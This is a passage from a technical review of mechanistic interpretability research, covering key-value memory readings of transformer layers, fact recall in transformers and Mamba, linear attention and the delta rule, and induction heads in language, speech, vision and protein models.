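The original tracing results came from GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing on 17 models from four families, with 100 facts per model. In most GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early feed-forward outputs had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

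The researchers then restored a hidden state but kept either the attention or the feed-forward outputs noisy, choosing the layers where the effects were most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored probability disappeared.

| Model | Attention held noisy | Feed-forward held noisy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

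Choe and colleagues think this test understates the role of attention, because information can reach the same place through other attention layers. In another test, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were related to the subject. In the Qwen-based models, removing early attention greatly reduced that count. They concluded that these models store many of their facts in attention.

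The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that early attention contributes more in Qwen models than in most others, while feed-forward layers matter in all four families. Removing attention could also hurt performance because attention carries parts of the subject's name to the last token, even if it stores no facts about the subject. The difference doesn't follow family lines exactly, since removing early attention also caused a clear drop in LLaMA-3.2-3B.

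### Gated layers and mixtures of experts

Many recent models use feed-forward layers with a third matrix. In the common SwiGLU design, each neuron compares the hidden state with two vectors, a gate vector g and an input vector u. Its weight is

Swish(x·g) × (x·u), where Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) lists Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen3 as SwiGLU models, while Gemma-2 uses a close variant called GeGLU. The output is still a weighted sum of values, one per neuron, but each value's weight no longer depends on a single key.

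Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that such a neuron can also subtract its value. Suppose g = (1, 0, 1) and u = (1, −1, 0). For the input (1, 0, 1), the dot products with g and u are 2 and 1, so the weight is about 1.76. For (1, 2, 1), they are 2 and −1, so the weight is about −1.76. The neuron adds its value for the first input and subtracts it for the second, even though the gate vector matches both equally well.

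Researchers disagree about which part to call the key. *MemoryLLM* calls the input vectors keys and treats the gate as a way of reweighting them. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* calls the final weight the key.

A mixture-of-experts layer contains several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) describes both gates and experts in terms of memory. If gₑ(x) is the router's score for expert e, the layer computes

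Σₑ gₑ(x) Σᵢ f(x·kₑᵢ) vₑᵢ

A neuron with weight 2 in an expert with score 0.6 contributes 1.2 times its value. If the router doesn't select the expert, the neuron contributes nothing, however well its key matches the input. So the texts that trigger a key depend on the router as well as the key.

### Are keys and values meaningful units?

The equation covers all these designs because it fits any layer with a nonlinear function between two matrices, even one with random weights. ROME's premise that any linear transformation can act as a memory is just as general. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains this premise before applying ROME to a state-space model. So the presence of key-value lookups, in this sense, in all transformers is not evidence that training leads them to a common solution. The empirical claim is that individual keys and values are meaningful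 units.

The nonlinear function gives this claim some substance. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a layer's keys and values are fixed except for their order and scale, though they could still be meaningless to us.

The key-value reading remains a common starting point. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) uses it to introduce feed-forward layers, and *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses it to study arithmetic. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) tested it most directly in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They compared a layer's own neurons with neurons in randomly initialized transformers and with the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few features.

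One of their measures, sparse probing, selects the few units whose activity differs most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment. It then measures how accurately a simple classifier can detect the property from those units alone. In another measure, a language model describes what activates a unit and uses the description to predict the unit's activity on new texts. The table gives results for a middle layer of each model. Both models have gated layers, so the units in the first two rows are the neurons' final weights.

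| Units | Probing, Gemma-2-2B | Probing, Llama-3.1-8B | Description, Gemma-2-2B | Description, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 0.827 | 0.876 | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Keys, ten largest weights only | 0.768 | 0.832 | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| SAE features | 0.846 | 0.879 | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Random transformer | 0.798 | 0.837 | 0.679 | 0.656 |

In Gemma, the keys score 0.019 below the SAE features and 0.029 above random weights on probing. The margins of error for the keys and the SAE features are about 0.16, so this test can't establish a ranking. Ye and colleagues suggest that random weights score high because the classifiers can pick up incidental signals in the data. Descriptions separate trained keys from random ones more clearly in Llama. In both models, keeping only the ten largest weights for each token brings the keys close to the SAE features on this measure.

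One of the researchers also judged 50 keys and 50 SAE features from Gemma-2-2B without knowing which were which, using the ten texts that activated each one most. This annotator found no clear pattern for 36 of the keys and 35 of the SAE features. Geva and colleagues' annotators found a pattern for every key, but they counted any pattern that appeared in at least three of 25 texts, and their model was smaller and had no gates. Since most of both sets were uninterpretable to the Gemma annotator, it means little that the keys were nearly as interpretable as the SAE features. The Gemma annotator did not judge units from a random transformer, so we don't know how many would have seemed meaningful by chance.

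Ye and colleagues then matched each value to the feature with the most similar output vector in a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate the feed-forward layer with fewer active neurons at a time. Only 5.7% of the values had a very close match (a cosine similarity above 0.9), and 41% lacked even a rough match (above 0.3). In samples of 50, the annotator could interpret 23 of the neurons with a close match but only 9 of those without one. Two ways of dividing up the same layer can produce largely different units, and the few they share seem to be the most meaningful.

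Gerstner and Schütze found a regularity that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of texts by computing the cosine similarity between each neuron's input and output vectors. A neuron with a positive similarity tends to strengthen the direction it detects, while one with a negative similarity tends to weaken it. These similarities can be compared across models because rotating the residual stream rotates both vectors together and leaves their similarity unchanged.

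In 12 models from six families, including Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the median similarity was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. Random weights would give a median near zero at every depth, so training must have produced the trend. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the strengthening neurons add detail to the model's representation of a subject, an early step in recalling facts about it. But the trend describes whole layers, so two models could share it even if no key in one had a counterpart in the other.

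## Key-value lookups in other sub-modules and architectures, from 2021

A trained feed-forward layer uses the same keys and values for every input. Attention performs the same operation but computes new keys and values for each input, by multiplying each token's hidden state by the trained matrices W_k and W_v.

### Attention as a lookup

Suppose a query's dot products with the keys of three tokens are 2, 0 and 1, the same scores as in the feed-forward example. ReLU left them as the weights 2, 0 and 1. Attention uses softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. This gives 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The head's output is 0.67v₁ + 0.09v₂ + 0.24v₃. (A real head first divides the scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key.)

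Because softmax weights always add up to 1, a head returns an average of the values even when no key matches. If all three scores were −5, a ReLU layer would add nothing, while attention would return a third of each value. The two also differ in capacity, because a feed-forward layer has one entry per neuron while attention's memory gains an entry with every token. The work of comparing every query with every key grows with the square of the text's length.

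### Writing pairs into a matrix

Linear attention avoids this growth by storing all the pairs in one matrix of fixed size. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, derived the simplest version by removing the softmax. The output for a query q is then the sum of the terms vⱼ(kⱼ·q). With the vectors written as columns, each term equals (vⱼkⱼᵀ)q, where vⱼkⱼᵀ is a matrix containing the product of every entry of the value with every entry of the key. All the terms multiply the same q, so we can add up the matrices first:

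y = (Σⱼ vⱼkⱼᵀ) q = Wq

The layer no longer needs to keep each token's key and value. Instead, it stores them together in a matrix W, which it replaces with W + vkᵀ for each new token and reads by multiplying by a query. Schlag and colleagues note that, apart from normalisation, this is a design from the early 1990s in which one network writes temporary "fast weights" for another.

The table shows how three writes change a memory whose keys and values have two entries each. The last two rows show two ways of making the third write.

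| Pair written | W afterwards (by row) | Read with k₁ | Read with k₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁ = (1, 0), v₁ = (5, 2) | (5, 0), (2, 0) | (5, 2) | – |
| k₂ = (0, 1), v₂ = (1, 4) | (5, 1), (2, 4) | (5, 2) | – |
| k₃ = (0.6, 0.8), v₃ = (10, 0), by addition | (11, 9), (2, 4) | (11, 2) | (13.8, 4.4) |
| The same pair, by the delta rule | (8.72, 5.96), (−0.64, 0.48) | (8.72, −0.64) | (10, 0) |

The first two keys are perpendicular, so neither write disturbs the other. The third key overlaps with both, so after its pair is added, a read with k₁ also returns 0.6 of v₃, and a read with k₃ returns parts of all three values. A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular keys, so the matrix can hold at most d pairs without interference. When Schlag and colleagues trained models to recall random pairs using 64-entry keys, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs, while softmax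 attention had trouble only above 500.

They proposed the delta rule as a better way to write. The layer first reads what W already returns for the new key and then writes only the difference:

W′ = W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

The number β sets how far the new value replaces the old one. The layer computes β from the input, and it lies between 0 and 1. In the table, β is 1, and the newest pair reads back exactly, although the first is still disturbed. When β is 1 and the key has length 1, the update is the ROME formula with C set to the identity matrix. At every token, a delta-rule layer thus makes the kind of change that Meng and colleagues made to a trained transformer to edit one fact.

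The delta rule also helped with ordinary text. In small models trained on Wikipedia articles, it lowered the perplexity of linear attention from 38.3 to 35.5, compared with 34.1 for softmax attention. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) attributes the weakness of plain linear attention to its lack of normalisation and sharpness, as well as to interference. If the three scores above were ten times larger, softmax would give the first token more than 99.9% of the weight, while linear attention would still give it only twice the weight of the third.

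### State-space models and a common equation

A fixed-size memory can also make room by letting old pairs fade:

W_t = γ_t W_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

If γ were 0.5 at the second write in the table, a read with k₁ would return (2.5, 1) instead of (5, 2). *Test-time regression* (Wang, Shi and Fox, 2025) reviews work showing that the state-space layers of Mamba and Mamba-2 are equivalent to linear attention with a factor like γ.

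A state-space model updates its state by x(t+1) = A(t)x(t) + B(t)u(t) and outputs C(t)x(t). *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in treating C as the query, B as the key and the input u as the value, while the A matrices control forgetting. To find how strongly one token affects a later one, we multiply the later token's C by all the A matrices in between and by the earlier token's B. The result works like an attention weight, although the model never computes it as one.

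*Test-time regression* derives all these layers from a single problem, which is to find a function m that maps each key kᵢ so far close to its value vᵢ, and then output m(q). The layers differ in how they weight the pairs, which kinds of function they allow, and how they fit the function. Linear attention fits a matrix as if no two keys overlapped, which explains the interference in the table. Softmax attention keeps every pair instead of fitting a matrix, and averages the values, giving most weight to those whose keys are near the query. *Nested Learning* (2025) and *Multi-Mixer Models* (2026) also describe attention and its recurrent alternatives as memories that map keys to values. *Depth Memory* (2026) applies the idea across a network's depth, where each layer adds a pair to a memory that passes through the network.

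As with feed-forward layers, the shared equation is not evidence of universality, because engineers, not trained networks, converged on it. State-space models grew out of research on approximating signals with polynomials, and researchers discovered the equivalence with linear attention later. Training can determine the content of the keys and values, and where in the text and the network models use them.

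### Swapping keys and values between prompts

Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, tested what keys and values do in seven trained language models. They paired prompts of equal token length about different facts. While a model processed one prompt, they replaced its keys, its values or both with those from the other prompt. They stopped intervening after the first generated token.

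Replacing only the values made the models give the other prompt's answer in 50% (OLMo 2) to 90% (Qwen 2.5) of cases. Replacing both the keys and the values always did so. Replacing only the keys did not make the models switch to the other answer, but they gave the right one in only about 30% to 40% of cases. Dinh and colleagues conclude that keys serve as an index and values as the stored content.

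Much of this follows from the equation. Attention is the only route between positions, so when the keys and values both come from the other prompt, nearly everything the last token receives concerns the other fact. When the original values remain, changing their proportions can't add content from the other prompt. The equation doesn't determine the spread from 50% to 90%, which may partly reflect how each model tokenizes text, since tokenization determines which prompts have equal length and whether their subjects line up.

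In another experiment, more informative about learning, Dinh and colleagues chose passages from well-known books that a model could continue word for word. In a few heads, they set the keys of distinctive words to zero, such as "dormouse" and "caterpillar" in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. In most of the models, this damaged recall more than zeroing the keys of the same number of random words. In OLMo 2, where they changed every head, recall fell sharply when they zeroed the keys of distinctive words but hardly at all when they zeroed those of random words.

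This is consistent with their view that models learn to use distinctive words as retrieval cues, but the test has two weaknesses. A zero key gives a score of 0, which softmax still gives some weight, as it did for the second token in the example above. Distinctive words also carry more information about a passage than random words, so losing them should hurt recall more under almost any account of how recall works.

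### Fact recall in Mamba

Mamba is a harder test of whether networks learn to use lookups in the same way, because it has neither attention heads nor separate feed-forward layers. Each of its blocks has two paths. One applies a matrix W_a, a short convolution, and then the state-space layer, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The other applies a matrix W_g to form a gate. The block multiplies the outputs of the two paths entry by entry, applies an output matrix W_o, and adds the result to the residual stream.

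In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) traced 400 facts through a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters. They replaced the subject's name with another name, such as Michael Jordan with Pelé, instead of adding noise to it. Restoring the hidden state had strong effects at the last token of the subject's name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in the later layers. Meng and colleagues had found the same two sites in GPT-2 XL.

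The components did not match as well. The state-space outputs had strong effects only at the late site, like attention in GPT models. But no component of Mamba had strong effects only at the early site, whereas the feed-forward layers do in Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of about the same size. Mamba recalls facts at the same point in the text as a transformer, but the steps are separated by depth rather than by component. Up to layer 46, the hidden state matters almost exclusively at the subject, and after that almost exclusively at the end of the prompt. The switch is sharper than in Pythia.

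Sharma and colleagues also applied ROME to each of the three matrices, using 2,000 false statements. Edits to each matrix scored well across a range of early and middle layers, and edits to W_o scored best. Edits to W_g failed abruptly at some middle layers, and edits to W_a in early layers often did not carry over to paraphrases. Hase and colleagues' work on transformers suggests that these successful edits are weak evidence of where Mamba stores its facts.

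The researchers also compared how the models get from a subject to an answer. For each of 26 relations, such as the sport a person plays, they estimated a linear map (plus a constant) from five examples and used it in place of the model's own computation. The maps recovered more than half of the facts for 10 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. In both models, they did poorly on relations with many possible answers.

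Endy and colleagues traced how information moves more precisely by setting the attention-like weights between chosen tokens to zero, nine layers at a time. They compared Mamba, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2 on 672 facts that all four models recalled correctly. In every model, zeroing the weights from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers made the correct answer much less probable.

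Other links differed by architecture. GPT-2 depended on the words that express the relation, such as "is owned by", in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on them in later layers. Llama 3 and Mistral, two other transformers, resembled GPT-2. In Mamba and Falcon-Mamba, cutting the last token's link to itself in the final layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, but Endy and colleagues do not explain why.

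Sharma and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite about relations. When they blocked the flow of information from words other than the subject to every later token in Mamba's early and middle layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to half. But Endy and colleagues cut only the direct link to the last token, so both results could hold if Mamba first passes the relation through the tokens in between.

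Sharma and colleagues speculate that predicting text from left to right leads different architectures to recall facts at the end of a name, because that is where a model can first recognize the subject. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes this less likely to be the full explanation. A masked diffusion model fills in hidden words using text on both sides, so it can recognize the subject at earlier positions in the name too. Yet tracing showed the same two sites, with feed-forward layers dominating the early one and attention the late one. The early effect was weaker than in left-to-right models, even for facts on which the models were equally confident, so reading order may affect how concentrated recall is without determining its location.

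### Facts in attention layers

Under the equation, transformers can also store facts in attention, and Choe and colleagues argued that Qwen models do. When a token attends to itself, its hidden state passes through W_v and the head's output matrix, both fixed after training. Together, these matrices can map a subject to its properties, much as the second matrix of a feed-forward layer can. Endy and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Nichani and colleagues that shallow transformers can store facts efficiently in their value matrices as well as in their feed-forward layers.

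Choe and colleagues tested whether early attention in Qwen only gathers the parts of a subject's name by using 100 prompts whose subjects were single tokens. Restoring early attention still had a larger effect in two Qwen-based models than in GPT-2 XL, so gathering can't fully explain the effect. But attention may not hold the facts itself, since it could also convert the name into a form that later feed-forward layers need.

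They then looked for a design choice that would explain the difference. The last column of the table shows where they judged recall to be concentrated.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons per layer | Attention heads in total | Recall concentrated in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1,200 | Early feed-forward |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 512 | Early feed-forward |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 1,024 | Early feed-forward |
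| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8,960 | 336 | Early attention |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 13,824 | 1,920 | Early attention |

Neither column of sizes separates the two groups. The LLaMA and Qwen models also share a form of attention in which several heads use the same keys and values. Vocabulary size does not explain the pattern either. Choe and colleagues suspect that a combination of design and training does.

The DeepSeek models are Qwen and LLaMA models trained further on the outputs of a larger model, and in the tracing results they generally kept the pattern of the model they started from. The division between attention and feed-forward layers therefore seems to form during the original training and persist after it. But GPT-2 Large, unlike the other GPT models, showed a sizeable effect of early attention. The study includes only one training run of each model, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes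 from architecture, data or chance.

### Images and speech

*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) adapted the method that Geva and colleagues had used on words to image classifiers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Most versions add a class token, from which the final matrix computes a score for every class. Vilas and colleagues multiplied the values in each layer by that matrix to find which classes each value favoured. They also treated attention's fixed weight matrices as keys and values, so they compared what attention and feed-forward layers store in their weights.

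They studied seven models that differed in size, training data and design. In the deeper layers, the values resembled particular classes more closely than in a network with random weights, and the closest matches were in feed-forward layers. They then checked whether the five most active keys for a patch led to a value that ranked the correct class among its top five. For feed-forward layers, this happened most often just before the final block. In all but one model, it was also more common there for images that the model classified correctly.

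The exception, a model that averages all the patches instead of using a class token, made little use of such lookups. Vilas and colleagues suspect that it spreads each class across many values. The output design also helps explain where the lookups occur. In a model with a class token, the final feed-forward layer can't influence the prediction through the patches, because no later attention layer passes their information on. The feed-forward layer before it is the last one that can. So the seven models, though of the same general type, share the lookup only where the output design favours it. Vilas and colleagues did not remove any values, so it is unclear whether the lookups cause the correct answers.

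Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran such a test on a speech model in *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*. They searched for feed-forward keys that respond to particular speech sounds, to male or female speakers, or to a range of pitch. They then set the values belonging to the male or female keys to zero in a model they had fine-tuned to identify speakers. The table shows the increase in identification errors, in percentage points.

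| Values removed | Male speakers | Female speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 22.4 | 2.2 |
| Female | 4.1 | 18.6 |

Each group is a control for the other, so general damage to the network can't explain the result. But the extra training may have sharpened the division, since it made the activity patterns for gender and pitch much more distinct. Three of four speech models without this training had recognizable patterns for speech sounds, gender and pitch. The fourth, wav2vec 2.0, scored particularly low on gender and pitch.

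A single network can also use the same stored entries for words and images. Jung, Yu and Shim (2025), in *Prompt the Unseen*, connected an image encoder to a Llama language model and trained only a linear layer between them, so the language model's feed-forward layers had learned from text alone. They gave the combined model images, each with the coordinates of one object, and recorded the three most active keys in each layer. One key in layer 16 responded most often to objects labelled "tooth", "lip" and "smile", and its value favoured the words "teeth", "tooth" and "dental".

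Throughout the model, the objects that activated a key had more similar labels than randomly chosen objects. From about layer 15, the values of the active keys also predicted the object's name better than random values from the same layer. Both results held for objects whose names the researchers had left out of the connecting layer's training. A random direction might also pass the first test, as with Geva and colleagues' keys. The result for the values is more persuasive, but the connecting layer had learned to produce inputs from which this language model could name objects. The experiment therefore shows one network reusing its lookups on a new kind of data, but not whether a network trained only on images would have learned the same ones.

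## Induction heads across architectures and domains, from 2022

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Unlike a feed-forward lookup, it retrieves from the text the model is processing, so it also works on sequences that were not in the training data.

### The circuit on "A B C A B"

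The usual circuit needs two heads in different layers. At every position, a previous-token head attends to the token just before and writes that token's identity into the residual stream, alongside the position's own token. In a later layer, the induction head compares the current token with the previous token recorded at each position. In the example below, the model has processed "A B C A B", so the induction head's query represents B. A match scores 5 and anything else scores 0.

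| Position | Token | Predecessor, from the first head | Score | Attention after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | A | 0 | 0.7% |
| 3 | C | B | 5 | 97.4% |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.7% |
| 5 | B | A | 0 | 0.7% |

The value at position 3 represents C, so the head's output is almost entirely C, which makes C the most likely next token. A standard one-layer transformer can't do this because the attention score between two positions depends only on their hidden states, and without an earlier head, the hidden state at C contains no information about the B before it.

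*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also reports evidence of a different implementation in GPT-2. An earlier head finds the first B, at position 2, and copies that position to the current token. The induction head then adds one and attends to position 3. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained can't do this, because they don't add information about position to the residual stream. This is weak universality within a single primitive, since the algorithm is the same but its implementation depends partly on the architecture.

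Reading either circuit from the weights of a large model is difficult, so Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output must make that token more likely (copying). The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention on that token, which would be 0.974 in the table. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well through ordinary word associations. But a high score doesn't show which of the two circuits a model uses.

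By this test, induction heads are widespread but make up a small share of all heads. According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), about 3% of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more, and some score as high as 0.98. Saldaña Ulloa (2026) tested eight small open models in *Reading Without a Reader*. The best head in each scored between 0.869 and 0.978, while a random head would score about 0.011.

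### Sudden formation in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion parameters, to find out whether induction heads explain in-context learning. They defined in-context learning as a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token.

In models with more than one layer, this difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, usually between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. (A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.) Induction heads appeared in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. These changes did not occur in ordinary one-layer models. In the small models, the transition came earlier, at roughly 1 to 3 billion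 tokens. In Pythia, the previous-token heads Trott found, which the usual circuit requires, appeared after about 2 billion tokens.

The two changes might have a common cause without one producing the other. To test this, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each key is a mixture of the current token's key and the previous one's:

k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own s, between 0 and 1. In "A B C A B", the key at C can then contain B without an earlier head. One-layer models with this change went through the transition, and two-layer models with it did so earlier than usual. Ordinary one-layer models therefore seem to miss the transition because they can't combine a token with its predecessor.

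Ablation gives the most direct evidence. In small models without feed-forward layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The effect was also clear in small models with feed-forward layers, but it is harder to interpret because those layers may depend on the removed heads in other ways. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their larger models and had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training. They acknowledge that, in those models, other circuits combining several heads may have formed at the same time and account for much of the improvement.

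They trained each model only once, so their experiments provide little evidence about differences between seeds. The transition recurred when they trained the small models on a different dataset of only books. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that induction heads also appeared reliably in Redwood's two-layer models. His team replaced the attention of the previous-token head with attention to exactly the preceding token, which recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. A similarly idealised induction head recovered only about 65%, and a version that also matched the last two tokens recovered another 10%. The previous-token head is thus close to the textbook description, but the trained induction head does more than the simple rule.

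Saldaña Ulloa found that the importance of induction heads varies more than their scores. Removing the highest-scoring head impaired copying significantly more than removing random heads did in OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 models. A high prefix-matching score alone is therefore not enough to determine how much a model depends on a head. Olsson and colleagues warned that similar heads may take over when one is removed, so the GPT-2 result doesn't show that those models copy by other means.

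### Copying words instead of tokens

Some heads that pass the random-token test also respond to similar items, not only identical ones. In a 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that attended to the corresponding next word in a translation of the same sentence. It had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20, so it found the right place in the text but did not always make the model more likely to predict the token there. Another head worked on lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number stood for a combination of categories, such as a month and an animal. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines with the right combination, out of four possible combinations.

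A head that copies one token at a time is poorly suited to translation, because a word can have three tokens in one language and two in another. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, proposed that models also have concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names. They used patching to look for these heads in four language models with about seven or eight billion parameters. They gave a model a random sequence followed by a name or phrase of several tokens, then repeated the random sequence. Just before the phrase was due to recur, they took one head's output and inserted it into a run in which the first half of the text was different. A head that carries only the next token should raise the probability of the phrase's first token, so they looked for heads that raised the probability of its second token.

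The heads that did so most strongly were mostly different from those that copied random tokens. They tended to be in the early middle layers and attended to the last token of the phrase instead of its first. Meng and colleagues had located recalled facts at the last token of a subject's name, so the last token is a plausible place to find the meaning of a phrase. A head that carried several tokens at once would also pass the test, so Feucht and colleagues repeated it with random tokens in place of phrases. The largest effects were then less than about a third as strong.

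Ablation separated the two groups further. Feucht and colleagues gave the models lists of ten words to copy, translate, or replace with synonyms or antonyms. The results for Llama-2-7B were:

| Heads removed | Nonsense tokens | English words, copied exactly | Translation, synonyms, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction heads | Copying failed | Little effect | Little effect |
| Concept induction heads | Little effect | Little effect | Accuracy fell |

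Each removal spared the task that the other one harmed, so general damage can't explain this pattern. The models could still copy English words after either removal, presumably because they can copy them by either route. When the researchers removed 32 token induction heads and asked Llama-2-7B to copy a sentence, it paraphrased it instead. Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as a shorter one meant to do the same thing.

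Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B in the main test, but removing token heads had less clear effects in Pythia. The evidence supports two kinds of copying that recur across these models, though some heads contribute to both. One head in Llama-2-7B ranked third for copying tokens but also attended to the ends of phrases. Some concept heads in OLMo-2 had been token heads earlier in training.

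Researchers have also named other recurring types of head. Retrieval heads copy relevant information from elsewhere in a long text. Successor heads promote the next item in a familiar order, such as Tuesday after Monday. They rely on an order learned in training, so they don't need an earlier example in the text.

### Induction in Mamba

Mamba has no attention heads, but it can also continue repeated sequences. Wang and colleagues matched features between a transformer and a Mamba model, and also traced how a 24-layer, 130-million-parameter Mamba model continues these sequences. They used path patching, a version of patching in which a replaced activation can affect the output only along chosen routes. This can separate a component's direct contribution from what later components do with it.

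Replacing the state in layer 17 reduced the score of the correct token the most. Layer 20 had a weaker effect, and most other layers had little. Wang and colleagues then traced the information in layer 17 back to where it entered the state. To continue "A B C A B" with C, the model must store the fact that C followed B. A transformer's induction head reads this from the position of C. Mamba writes it into its state one position later, at the second A, where the short convolution in each block, which combines a few neighbouring positions, merges B and C. When B recurs, the model reads C from the state.

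Transformers and Mamba both combine a token with its predecessor, store the result as a key and a value, and retrieve the value when the key recurs. Mamba's convolution serves the same function as the previous-token head, much as the mixed keys did in Olsson and colleagues' one-layer transformers. Part of the similarity may come from Mamba's design, which includes a component that can combine neighbouring tokens within a layer, although the model still had to learn to use it this way during training.

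Mamba's design doesn't explain the delay. The model could write the pair into its state as soon as it reaches C, and Wang and colleagues don't know why this happens later. They saw the same pattern in a preliminary analysis of another task, so it may be general to the model. They also acknowledge that they compared the circuits only qualitatively. The circuits match at the level of the algorithm, but the researchers didn't measure how similar they are or how similar two unrelated circuits would be.

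### Repeats in proteins

Proteins are chains of amino acids, and many contain a segment that occurs more than once. Mutations gradually change the copies, so natural repeats are often only approximate. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (*Induction Meets Biology*, 2026) studied how two transformers trained on proteins, ESM-3 and ESM-C, use these repeats. Both models fill in a hidden amino acid using the sequence on either side. The researchers hid one amino acid in one of two copies and tested whether the model could infer it from the other copy.

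| Type of repeat | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies in a random sequence | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Identical copies in a natural protein | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Approximate copies in a natural protein | 79.0% | 79.7% |

Up to half of the amino acids differed between approximate copies. The hidden amino acid was always the same in both copies, but an amino acid next to it differed, which disrupted the local match.

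For each task, Pomerants and colleagues looked for a small circuit that preserves most of the model's performance. They ranked components by their estimated effect on the answer, then kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the activations of the rest. The replacements came from an altered protein in which every amino acid in the visible copy had been swapped for a similar one. They scored a circuit by its faithfulness:

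F = (L_circuit − L_altered) / (L_full − L_altered)

L is the average log probability of the correct amino acid. If L is −0.1 for the full model, −3.1 on the altered proteins and −0.5 for the circuit, F is 2.6/3, or about 0.87, just above the researchers' threshold of 0.85.

In ESM-3, about 14% of the attention heads and feed-forward layers were enough to handle identical repeats, and about 17% were enough for approximate ones. The three circuits overlapped considerably, and the one for approximate repeats contained most of the other two. The approximate-repeat circuit also preserved more of the model's performance on identical repeats than the circuits found for those repeats. The identical-repeat circuits did not fully recover performance on approximate repeats. The model thus seems to use a shared set of components for both kinds of repeat and add others when the copies differ. These results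 cover only the cases that the models got right, which excludes roughly a fifth of the approximate repeats.

The core includes induction heads, which attend from the hidden amino acid to its counterpart in the other copy. The search consistently selected 149 attention heads in ESM-3, of which only seven were induction heads. Another 99 attended to positions a fixed distance before or after the current one, and 43 favoured particular amino acids. In the middle layers, the induction heads were the first components to promote the correct answer directly, and feed-forward layers refined it later.

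The task also requires a change to the circuit. In "A B C A B", the model can use the current token, B, as the search key. It can't search for a hidden amino acid in this way, so it has to use the neighbouring amino acids to find the corresponding position. The fixed-distance heads can supply this context from both sides, while the previous-token head in text supplies it only from the left.

Some of the added components are specific to biology. Many important neurons respond to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution, and these neurons matter most in the early layers. They could help the model line up two copies that have diverged. Biologists' methods for aligning proteins rely on similar groups. Pomerants and colleagues also found neurons in ESM-3 for properties related to a protein's three-dimensional shape, which they did not find in ESM-C. They suggest that the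 models differ because ESM-3 was also trained on data about structure and function.

This is strong evidence that the induction circuit can develop from data other than language. But both models are transformers from the same family, so the experiment does not test the effect of changing the architecture.

### In-context learning from DNA

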